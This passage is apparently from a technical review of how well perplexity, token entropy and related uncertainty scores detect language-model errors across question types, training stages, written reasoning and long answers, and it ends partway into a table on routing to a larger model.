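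The result also depends on the prompt. In a check on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, different versions of the test classified at least 92% of the questions the same way on average, but only about 80% when one version had no worked examples. Some of that disagreement may be due to formatting, since the test requires an exact match within a few tokens. Still, the disagreement affects a larger share of questions than the errors the papers are meant to explain.

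Finally, some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. One of the six examples listed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* is a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", and the answer counted as an error is "species richness", which is the usual scientific term. Another question is about who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the original series, and the model's answer was Molly Parker, who played the role in the remake.

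Both teams filtered out synonyms and near matches before measuring certainty, and a manual check of 40 errors in *HACK* found only one that was essentially correct. But correct answers tend to have high probability, so those mislabelled as errors are likely to be above the certainty threshold. If 1 in 40 errors is mislabelled and a fifth of all errors are above the threshold, up to an eighth of the high-certainty errors could be correct answers.

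Models sometimes give a wrong answer with high probability even though they answer the same question correctly under another prompt. Rephrasing the question could reveal some of these errors, but not a wrong answer that the model repeats under every prompt.

### False passages in the prompt

The false information can also come from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had a language model rewrite the supporting passages to be plausible but false. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the true passage and 15 times with the false one.

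The models often gave consistently wrong answers when they were given false passages. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with the false one. The measured uncertainty on these questions stayed low even though the passage conflicted with the training data, and for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B it fell.

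They did not measure uncertainty with perplexity or token entropy. Their score uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the $K$ largest logits at a step, the uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k + 1)}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit lowers this score but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 10 and 8 give a score of 0.10, while logits of 20 and 18 give 0.05. The comparison also used only the most confident tokens of each answer, so it could have missed a doubtful name.

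In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the president of the United States is. It began its answer with "Joe", which was out of date but had been correct when the model was trained. When given a passage claiming that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it began with "Ol" instead. The probability of the first token rose from 0.984 to above 0.99999, counting only the five tokens whose logits the paper lists in each case, so the invented name would have looked like the safer answer by perplexity.

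In systems that look up documents before answering, low perplexity may show only that the answer matches the document. Zhou and colleagues did not report perplexity's AUROC (how well it separates right from wrong answers) with and without the false passages, so the size of their effect on it is unknown.

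## Why a correct answer can get a low-confidence score

A correct answer can get a low likelihood score when a question has several acceptable answers, because a model that has learned them divides its probability among them.

Suppose someone asks a model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and it gives "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" a probability of 0.5 each. Both answers are right, but the entropy over them is 0.69 nats, and so is the surprisal of whichever one the model writes. If the question is instead which faction Oliver Cromwell fought for, and the model again gives each name a probability of 0.5, the entropy and surprisal are still 0.69 nats, but the model is guessing, and "Royalists" is wrong. No score computed from these probabilities alone can distinguish the two cases. Semantic entropy is also 0.69 nats in both, because it merges different phrasings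 of the same answer, and these two names mean different things.

The question about factions comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), which also describes the general case. If a question has $N$ valid answers and the model divides its probability equally among them, each has a probability of $1/N$ and a surprisal of $\ln N$. With ten valid answers, the surprisal is 2.30 nats, the same as for a one-in-ten guess.

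Real models spread their probability in this way. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024, *MAQA*) had models list all the answers to questions such as who the original judges on a talent show were. When a model answered correctly, the probability of its most likely first token was lower for questions with more valid answers. The combined probability of the five most likely tokens stayed about the same, so the probability seems to have moved to other plausible answers. Asking Llama-3-8B to list the more likely answers first raised the AUROC of first-token entropy from 0.60 to 0.79 on 50 questions with very long lists of answers. This may have helped because a fixed order leaves fewer acceptable choices at each step.

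### When entropy is a guide to error

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy works on questions with one answer and what goes wrong on the others. They compare the model's distribution over distinct answers, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$. For the Cromwell question, $p^*$ gives "Parliamentarians" a probability of 1. For the factions question, it might give each name 0.5. The model's average surprisal on answers drawn from $p^*$ has two parts:

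$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y) = H(p^*) + \sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ reflects how many valid answers there are and how evenly they share the probability. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more knowledge cannot reduce it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Tomov and colleagues use it to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

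When only one answer is valid, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the divergence is the surprisal of the correct answer. If the model's entropy is high, no answer can have a high probability, including the correct one, so the divergence must be large. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.50, neither has a probability above 0.80, so the divergence is at least 0.22.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. An entropy below about 0.20 means that one answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is right, the divergence is at most 0.05, and if it is wrong, the divergence is at least 3.0. A model with a small average divergence therefore cannot often give such a high probability to a wrong answer. For example, if the average is 0.3 and 80% of questions have entropy this low, the most probable answer is right on at least 87% of those questions. The guarantee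 weakens on questions about common misconceptions, where wrong answers with high probability raise the average.

Neither guarantee holds when the number of valid answers is unknown. For any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the divergence is zero if $p^*$ equals $p$, and at least $\ln K$ if the only valid answer is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In the factions example, these values are 0 and 0.69. Tomov and colleagues also note that if the valid answers were known to be about equally likely, high entropy would be a good sign. The same entropy can therefore be a good sign on one question and a bad sign on another.

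This proof applies only to scores computed from $p$. A reader can tell from the words "Name one of" that more than one answer is acceptable, so a method that also uses the question could still separate the two cases.

### One correct answer or several

Goloburda and colleagues tested how much this matters when answers are either right or wrong. They took questions from MAQA and had GPT-5 write three versions of each: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that leaves out a detail needed to answer it. People checked and edited the results, which left 539 triplets. The versions in each triplet cover similar subject matter because they come from the same question, unlike the separate question sets that Yang and colleagues compared.

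Five instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4.1, answered each question in one sentence, and GPT-5 graded the answers. The researchers then computed the prediction-rejection ratio for 16 methods. They discarded the least confident answers instead of replacing them with correct ones, and stopped after discarding 75% of the answers. The table gives averages over the five models for seven of the methods.

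| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One-answer and underspecified questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
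| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On questions with one correct answer, mean token entropy did as well as semantic entropy, even though it needs only one generated answer, and perplexity was only slightly worse. The best method was semantic density, which measures how much of the sampled answers' probability lies close in meaning to the answer being judged.

All 16 methods did worse on average, by 0.125 to 0.349, when questions had several correct answers. Sampling more answers did not solve the problem, because a model that can give several correct answers will produce different ones. Asking the model to state its confidence did not solve it either. The ratio for GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.855 on questions with one correct answer to 0.295 on questions with several.

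The changes behind these averages differed widely between models. For perplexity, more than four fifths of the drop came from the two most accurate models, Llama-3.3-70B (0.680 to 0.213) and GPT-4.1 (0.510 to 0.209). The ratio barely changed for Qwen2.5-14B (0.544 to 0.524), and semantic entropy improved for Llama-3.1-8B (0.611 to 0.640).

One explanation is that stronger models know more of the valid answers and spread their probability across them. A weak model that spreads its probability is usually guessing, so the spread is still a sign of error. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar pattern on programming problems, where larger models wrote many different correct solutions.

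Labeling errors could also be responsible. An answer counts as correct only if it is on the reference list, which may be incomplete. GPT-4.1 had only 44 answers marked wrong on these questions, compared with 128 for Llama-3.1-8B. If ten true answers were missing from the lists for each model, they would make up 23% of GPT-4.1's supposed errors but only 8% of Llama's. The two strongest models were also less accurate on questions with several acceptable answers, which is odd because those questions should be easier. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's marks 99.3% of the time, but they followed the same grading rules, so their agreement would not reveal gaps in the lists.

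### A stricter test

Tomov and colleagues measured how well scores track the divergence between the model's distribution and the true one. They estimated the true distribution, $p^*$, by counting the Wikipedia passages that state each answer. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, so $p^*$ was 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. They built two test sets this way, one of 468 questions from MAQA and one of 2,553 from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions from real searches.

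Their measure is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger divergence gets the less confident score. As with AUROC, a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, and the ranges below cover all six.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
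| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |

These near-chance results on MAQA do not show that the scores fail to separate true answers from false ones. Suppose a model answers "Elsa" with a probability of 0.99 and "Anna" with 0.01. Both answers are true, yet the model's divergence from the Wikipedia proportions is 0.89, higher than if it had given a question's only correct answer a probability of 0.5. Someone who wants the name of one princess doesn't need the model to match those proportions. The smaller drop that Goloburda and colleagues found is more relevant to sorting right answers from wrong ones.

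The two studies do agree about stronger models. Tomov and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. As size increased, the result for the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.72 to 0.80 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.63 to 0.52 on MAQA. In this comparison, they did not mark individual replies against an incomplete list of acceptable answers, which makes it more likely that the explanation based on knowledge is at least partly right.

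### Questions that leave something out

An underspecified question has a different problem: the model cannot know which question the person meant to ask. Its probability for an answer $y$ can be written as a sum over possible readings $r$ of the question:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid r, x)$$

If the model gives two readings of a question a probability of 0.5 each and would always answer each one correctly, the two different answers get 0.5 each, as in the factions example. If it gives one reading 0.95 and gives an answer 0.95 under that reading, that answer gets at least 0.90 and looks safe, even if the person meant something else.

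Goloburda and colleagues mostly found the second pattern. One of their examples is a question about an officially recognised Indian language spoken "in that region", with no region named. The models nearly always answered such questions instead of asking what the person meant. Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification or declined to answer on 19 of the 539 questions, Qwen on 4, and the other three models on none. However, the researchers had prompted the models to give only the answer, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models would ask in an ordinary conversation.

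For Gemma-3-12B, answers to underspecified questions tended to get more confident scores than wrong answers to clear questions, so a threshold set to catch ordinary errors would miss many of the answers to underspecified questions. When these questions were mixed with the single-answer ones, perplexity's ratio fell from 0.556 to 0.415. In this test, any direct answer to an underspecified question counts as an error, even if it is the one the person wanted, so the ratio partly measures how well a score identifies questions that need clarification.

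Yang and colleagues also saw models keep to one interpretation of a question. They asked Llama-3-8B which religion has the highest population in Africa and told it to give several answers. The reference answers differ because sources count populations differently, but the model gave two versions of "Christianity". On AmbigQA, the AUROC of its first-token entropy was 0.79 for questions with one answer and 0.76 for those with several. On the researchers' own questions, which clearly ask for a list, it was 0.81 and 0.70, respectively.

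A model's sampled answers can reflect different readings of an ambiguous question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking how many levels *Pac-Man* has. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising) are acceptable answers. Because the sampled answers varied, an error predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance of a wrong answer at 74%.

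### Adding information about ambiguity

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes by estimating how ambiguous each question is. They trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another to predict errors on unambiguous ones, then weighted the two predictions by the estimated ambiguity. They tested six uncertainty scores on five models.

They report that the probability of the most likely answer often beat semantic entropy on ambiguous question sets. For Qwen3-14B without any information about ambiguity, the probability score had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.483 on AmbigQA, against 0.421 for semantic entropy. On a set of yes-or-no questions about which sources conflict, the ratios were 0.444 and 0.086, but that comparison rests on only eight wrong answers out of 100. Semantic entropy did better on AmbigQA for the other four models. For example,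 Llama-3.1-8B's ratio on the ambiguous questions was 0.463 with semantic entropy and 0.432 with the probability score. The probability score takes less compute and is competitive on ambiguous questions, but it is not reliably better.

Adding information about ambiguity improved both scores. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, human labels of which questions were ambiguous raised the ratio from 0.483 to 0.504 for the most likely answer's probability and from 0.421 to 0.471 for semantic entropy. Using estimated ambiguity instead of the labels raised the ratios to 0.512 and 0.513.

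Surprisingly, the estimate worked better than the labels it was trained to predict, even though its AUROC for identifying ambiguous questions was only 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But they built the estimate from features of the model's answers, so it may also contain other information about whether the answer is wrong. The gains from the human labels, 0.02 and 0.05, are therefore a cleaner measure of how much it helps to know that a question is ambiguous.

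## What instruction tuning, written reasoning and long answers do to the scores

A likelihood score that works on one model can fail on another version of the same model, or on the same model when it answers in a different format. Training on text prediction pushes a model's probabilities towards the rates at which its answers are right, but training to follow instructions or solve problems doesn't necessarily do this. In a long reply, the token probabilities may be a poor measure of the model's confidence in any particular fact.

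### Why a base model's confidence can match its accuracy

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why a base model should be calibrated over the meanings of its answers even though it is trained only on tokens. To measure this calibration, they sample 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and group those with the same meaning. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer.

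Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict the correct text better by giving its favourite answer less probability on all such questions. To see by how much, multiply the probability of every string that expresses the favourite answer by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. If $q$ is the probability of the favourite answer and $a$ is the share of cases in which it is right, the average surprisal of the correct text changes by

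$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln\left(1 - q + q e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

The slope of this function at $\tau = 0$ is $q - a$, so some adjustment lowers average surprisal unless confidence already equals accuracy. If confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, the best adjustment is $\tau = -0.44$, which lowers confidence to 0.6 and cuts average surprisal by 0.023 nats. Training on text prediction minimises surprisal, so it should produce adjustments like this one.

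But a model writes one token at a time, so to make the adjustment it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, before it has written the answer. It can do that only if it can predict how likely it is to reach its most common answer. This is easy for the capital of France, whatever the phrasing, but much harder for a maths problem that takes ten steps to solve.

The argument has three links, with different degrees of support:

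- A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its average surprisal. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
- Training finds every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, although earlier work proves a weaker version of it.
- The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can foresee the distribution of its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from such forecasts, but not that training would produce the circuit.

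More than 650 experiments tested the theory on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and the maths problems came from GSM8K, which is at grade-school level, and the more difficult OpenMathInstruct. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a step-by-step solution.

| Model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step by step |
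|---|---|---|---|
| Base | nearly always well calibrated | nearly always well calibrated | underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | often overconfident | often overconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Even base models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated on short replies, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Base models that reason step by step are underconfident, which can happen when their wrong solutions contain different mistakes. If 30 of 50 solutions to every problem reach the right answer and the other 20 make various slips, confidence is 0.6 on each problem, but the most common answer is always right.

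Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were both better calibrated than a third version, which was trained to imitate replies and then trained further on which of two replies people prefer. Imitation training has the same objective as text prediction, so under the theory it can preserve calibration. The loss of calibration may therefore be due more to the training method than to learning to follow instructions.

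One experiment tested whether calibration depends on a model's ability to foresee its own answer. It used small add-ons for five base models, trained to state immediately the answer that the model would eventually give. The worse an add-on did at this, the worse the model's calibration tended to be. Most of the cases that were hard for the add-ons were step-by-step replies, so the correlation may partly reflect some other effect of that format.

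All these results concern how often a model gives an answer, not the answer's perplexity. The two are closely related for a one-word answer from a base model, but they can differ widely for a full sentence because perplexity also depends on the wording.

### What later training changes

A calibration plot in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed a larger calibration error after instruction tuning, an early public sign of the problem. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended that test to up to 20 open-weight models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from factual recall to graduate-level science. The models answered with a single letter, and their confidence was the probability of that letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four letters summed to 1.

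Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one answer letter for almost every question, so their confidence hardly varied. Calibration error tended to be larger on questions that take several steps to answer than on factual questions.

Results for reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it more widely. Müller and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compares several options, and they suspect that training explains the difference. They could only observe finished models, so they could not test this. The "DeepSeek-R1" models were versions of Llama and Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Magistral rarely finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added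 an instruction to answer. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how concentrated its probabilities would be if it stopped by itself.

Müller and colleagues conclude that a model with such extreme probabilities can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, but their calibration plots cannot show this. If every right letter had a probability of 0.99999 and every wrong one 0.999, all the answers would fall into the top bin of the plot, but the AUROC would be 1. They argue that differences between such extreme values are mostly noise. They computed AUROCs, which would help to test this, but did not use them to judge the scores. Perplexity can still rank the answers of some instruction-tuned models, as Li and colleagues' TriviaQA results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show.

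Many developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If a model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and answer A is right for 60 of them and answer B for 40, it predicts the correct text best by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. A model that answers in those proportions earns a reward on 52 questions on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), whereas one that always answers A earns it on 60. Because the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on how confident the model was, it pushes the model towards complete confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

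*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, during further training. Over about 120 steps, its average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper's formula for confidence is the probability of the whole sequence, but a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of 0.9997 to reach 0.88, so these figures are probably averages per token or cover only the final answer.

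The table shows the averages over five maths tests before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| Calibration error where the model was overconfident | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 |

(The paper's own summary prints 0.248 for the calibration error after training and 0.796 for the AUROC before it, but neither matches the average of the five results it lists.)

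Overall calibration improved because the model solved more problems. Where it was overconfident, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew. AUROC fell on four of the five tests and rose on the other, with a small average drop. In this experiment, reinforcement learning changed the model's level of confidence much more than how well that confidence ranked the answers.

Any mixture of correct solutions to a problem earns the full reward under such schemes, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they also offer a proof that the best strategy is to put all the probability on a single solution. The reward discourages a model from switching between right and wrong answers, but it doesn't push the model to settle on one wording of a right answer.

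Their remedy is to have the model write a confidence figure after its solution, instead of relying on the solution's token probabilities. Training rewards that figure separately for matching the success rate. On the 2024 competition problems, the written figure had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.736 for the token probabilities after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Why an answer looks certain after written reasoning

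When a model reasons before it answers, most of the uncertainty lies in which conclusion the reasoning will reach. Write $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the final answer:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

The perplexity of the final answer depends only on the answer's probability given the reasoning before it. Suppose a model's reasoning arrives at 12 on 60% of runs and at 15 on the other 40%, and the model then writes the number it reached with a probability of 0.99. Every final answer gets a score of 0.99, although the model gives 12 only about 60% of the time. A high score therefore means only that the answer follows from the reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

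Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested how written reasoning affects the confidence of models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches with or without reasoning. As the written reasoning converges on 3, the model's confidence in that answer rises above its level without reasoning.

Reasoning usually raised accuracy in these tests, but it made sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy worse at ranking the answers. This pattern was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one only told to. Longer reasoning tended to go with lower confidence, so length alone does not explain the effect. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a good guide to correctness and often improved, as expected if the uncertainty is in the choice of reasoning. The effect may be smaller for questions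 without images, because a model given an image can misread it at the start and then reason consistently from the mistake.

Text-only models also commit to an answer well before they write it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measures a model's confidence in its eventual answer after each step of reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to maths problems, that confidence was mostly near its starting level or near its final level. In most of the solutions studied, a single sentence took the model from no clear guess to its final answer. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

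Welch, Ma and Müller and their colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their findings about ranking and calibration may not carry over to current models. Gemma 4 is newer, but the point at which a model settles on an answer does not show how well perplexity would rank its answers.

Müller and colleagues ran a separate experiment on long replies, using 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven datasets. They left out perplexity and token entropy because neither is limited to values between 0 and 1. One method they tested multiplies together the confidence values of all the tokens, and over hundreds of tokens the product was close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement among ten replies tracked accuracy much better than this product, the model's stated confidence, or the probability the model gave to its answer being true.

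Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues, although the earlier work found that step-by-step replies spoil calibration on maths. Two differences help reconcile the results. Müller and colleagues emphasise the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if a model is consistently underconfident. On multiple-choice questions, they also had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong, which makes agreement more likely than when a model must produce a number.

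### What the reasoning itself reveals

If the final answer looks certain whether or not it is correct, one alternative is to score the reasoning. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B attempt 300 grade-school maths problems. The average log-probability of the tokens in the first step of each solution had a rank correlation of only 0.166 with whether the final answer was correct. Because it covers only the first step, this result tests early confidence, not the answer's perplexity.

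A correlation with a right-or-wrong label is hard to compare with the other results, but it can be converted. If a share $c$ of the answers is correct and no scores are tied, the rank correlation $\rho$ and the AUROC $A$ are related by

$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,c\,(1-c)}\;(A - 0.5)$$

With 63% of the answers correct, a correlation of 0.166 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. Even a score that ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one would have a correlation of only 0.84.

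Zhao also reports that calibration error rises from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth, but this may be because the problems are harder, not because the reasoning is longer. The formula that turned log-probabilities into confidence gave every solution a value between 0.802 and 0.818 at the first step, and the average barely changed later, so the calibration error is roughly the gap between 0.81 and the accuracy. Only long solutions have an eighth step, and they probably belong to harder problems. If the model solved about half of those, the error would rise to about 0.31 without any change in the token probabilities.

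Zhao's preferred signal is whether the entropy of five answers sampled after each step ever rises. Solutions in which it never rose by more than a tiny amount were correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the rest. When used to rank solutions, however, the signal had a correlation of 0.200 with correctness, slightly above the 0.166 for a method that uses about 1,500 tokens per question.

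Scores that cover the whole solution seem to do better. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) finds that correct solutions have higher average token confidence than incorrect ones. Token confidence is the average surprisal of the few most likely tokens at a step, so it is high when one token has nearly all the probability and the others are very improbable. The paper also notes that an average over the whole solution can hide stretches of low confidence.

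*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) scored each maths solution by its least probable token instead of averaging over all tokens. This gave an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.78 for Llama-3.3-70B. Using the highest token entropy in the solution instead gave 0.78 and 0.69, respectively. The reasoning therefore contains information about correctness, but neither score was better on both models.

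### Scoring a long answer one name at a time

A reply of several paragraphs can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. A single perplexity for the whole reply cannot show which claims are false, and averaging over many tokens dilutes the effect of any one mistake. Researchers can instead score each entity, such as a name, date, place or citation. In a biography that says "Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton in 1819", the town and the year would get separate scores.

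Obeso and colleagues did this with replies to LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long, detailed factual answers, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. They computed an entity's "perplexity" from its least probable token and defined its "entropy" as the highest token entropy within it. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the entities by searching the web for evidence. The table gives AUROCs for these scores, a version of semantic entropy, and a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activity.

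| Questions | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| LongFact, long answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| LongFact, long answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
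| HealthBench, long answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 |
| HealthBench, long answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |

On short trivia answers from the smaller model, token entropy beat even the trained probe. On long answers, perplexity and token entropy both did much worse, even though each score covered only a few tokens. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, perplexity caught 75% of the smaller model's wrong trivia answers, but only 36% of the unsupported entities in its LongFact replies.

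A likely reason for this drop is that a long answer leaves the model free to choose what to mention. Dilution cannot explain it, because nothing is averaged over the reply. After "She also wrote", several titles may be correct, and each then gets a low probability, as with any question that has several correct answers. A trivia question usually has only one. Mistakes can also make later mistakes more probable. Once a model has invented a court case, it may give high probability to a judge and a date that fit the case, much as it may to a final answer that follows from faulty reasoning.

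Errors in the labels are another possible reason. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Short trivia answers are easier to check, so label errors probably lower the AUROCs more for long replies. Label errors may also exaggerate the advantage of the probes, which were trained on labels made in the same way and could have learned some of Claude's mistakes.

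A second dataset, HalluEntity, gave much weaker results. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 entities, about 15% of which were wrong. Surprisal and token entropy each had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, surprisal would flag roughly 600 of every 1,000 entities and catch 111 of the 150 wrong ones, compared with 90 if 600 entities were checked at random.

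These figures are weak evidence of how well a model's own probabilities detect its errors, because Llama-3-8B computed the scores for text that ChatGPT had written. Llama might give a true detail a low probability only because it had never learned that detail. Yeh and colleagues also averaged the scores of an entity's tokens instead of taking the most extreme score. Their "entities" include ordinary words such as "he" and "on", which they always counted as correct.

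Their data show why position matters in long text. Of the first six words of a sentence, 9% were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. The start of a sentence is often hard to predict because it could go in many directions, while the end has to fit what came before. Token probabilities can therefore be lower at the start of a sentence, where errors are rarer, than at the end.

Focus, the best method in the comparison, had an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and adds some of the uncertainty of the earlier words the model attended to. That last step reduces overconfidence late in a sentence, but it can also make a correct detail look doubtful if it follows a doubtful one.

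## Which answers the scores still help to sort

Perplexity and token entropy work best when the answer is short and names one person, place, date or thing; the question has one correct answer; every reply has the same format; and most of the model's errors are guesses. Few real uses meet all four conditions, so it is worth checking them before relying on a score. This requires a few hundred questions from the intended use, the model's answers with their token probabilities, and labels from a person or a judging model, not from word overlap.

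### Checking the conditions on labeled questions

In a longer reply, perplexity depends heavily on the words around the name. A user can test for this by computing perplexity over the whole reply and over the name alone. If the name alone gives a clearly higher AUROC, it is better to score only the name or ask for shorter replies.

When a question has several correct answers, a right answer can get scores similar to those of a guess, and perplexity did worse on such questions in the tests by Goloburda and colleagues. A reader can check for this by marking which labeled questions accept more than one answer and computing the AUROC separately for each group. Questions that leave out a necessary detail should form a third group, since the model may confidently answer a different question from the one intended.

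If some replies are a single name and others begin with a polite preamble, the score partly measures the format. Refusals cause a similar problem. Reading the 20 most confident and the 20 least confident replies usually reveals these differences. Computing the AUROC with and without refusals shows how much refusals affect the result.

The last condition fails when many of the errors are persistent. To estimate how many are, a user can take 50 wrong answers, ask the model each of those questions five more times at temperature 1, and count how often the same error returns. A user can also check the error rate among the most confident tenth of answers. If it is 8%, a stricter threshold is unlikely to push the error rate far below that.

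The user can also check whether perplexity does better than answer length. To do this, the user counts the tokens in each answer, treats shorter answers as more confident, and computes the AUROC of that count. If it matches perplexity's AUROC, the token probabilities may be adding nothing. The user can then compare only answers of similar length to see whether perplexity still separates right answers from wrong ones. For both scores, the user should decide whether high or low values count as confident before looking at the labels.

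A few hundred labeled answers are enough to reveal a large failure but too few to tell which of two scores with similar performance is better. With 150 correct and 150 wrong answers, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 runs from about 0.70 to 0.80. For a subgroup with 50 of each, it runs from about 0.65 to 0.85.

### Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model

Developers can run a small model on most questions and use a confidence score to pick out the doubtful ones for a larger, more expensive model. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with average log-probability, which has the same AUROC as perplexity. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, answered 931 to 999 ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro and 500 questions from TriviaQA per model, and the larger model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

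The main alternative was a trained router, a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the small model will answer correctly. Nguyen trained one for each small model on about 1,000 labeled MMLU-Pro questions, which took around two hours and cost $25 per model. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Log-probability, MMLU-Pro | Router, MMLU-Pro | Log-probability, TriviaQA | Router, TriviaQA |
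|---|---|---|---|---|
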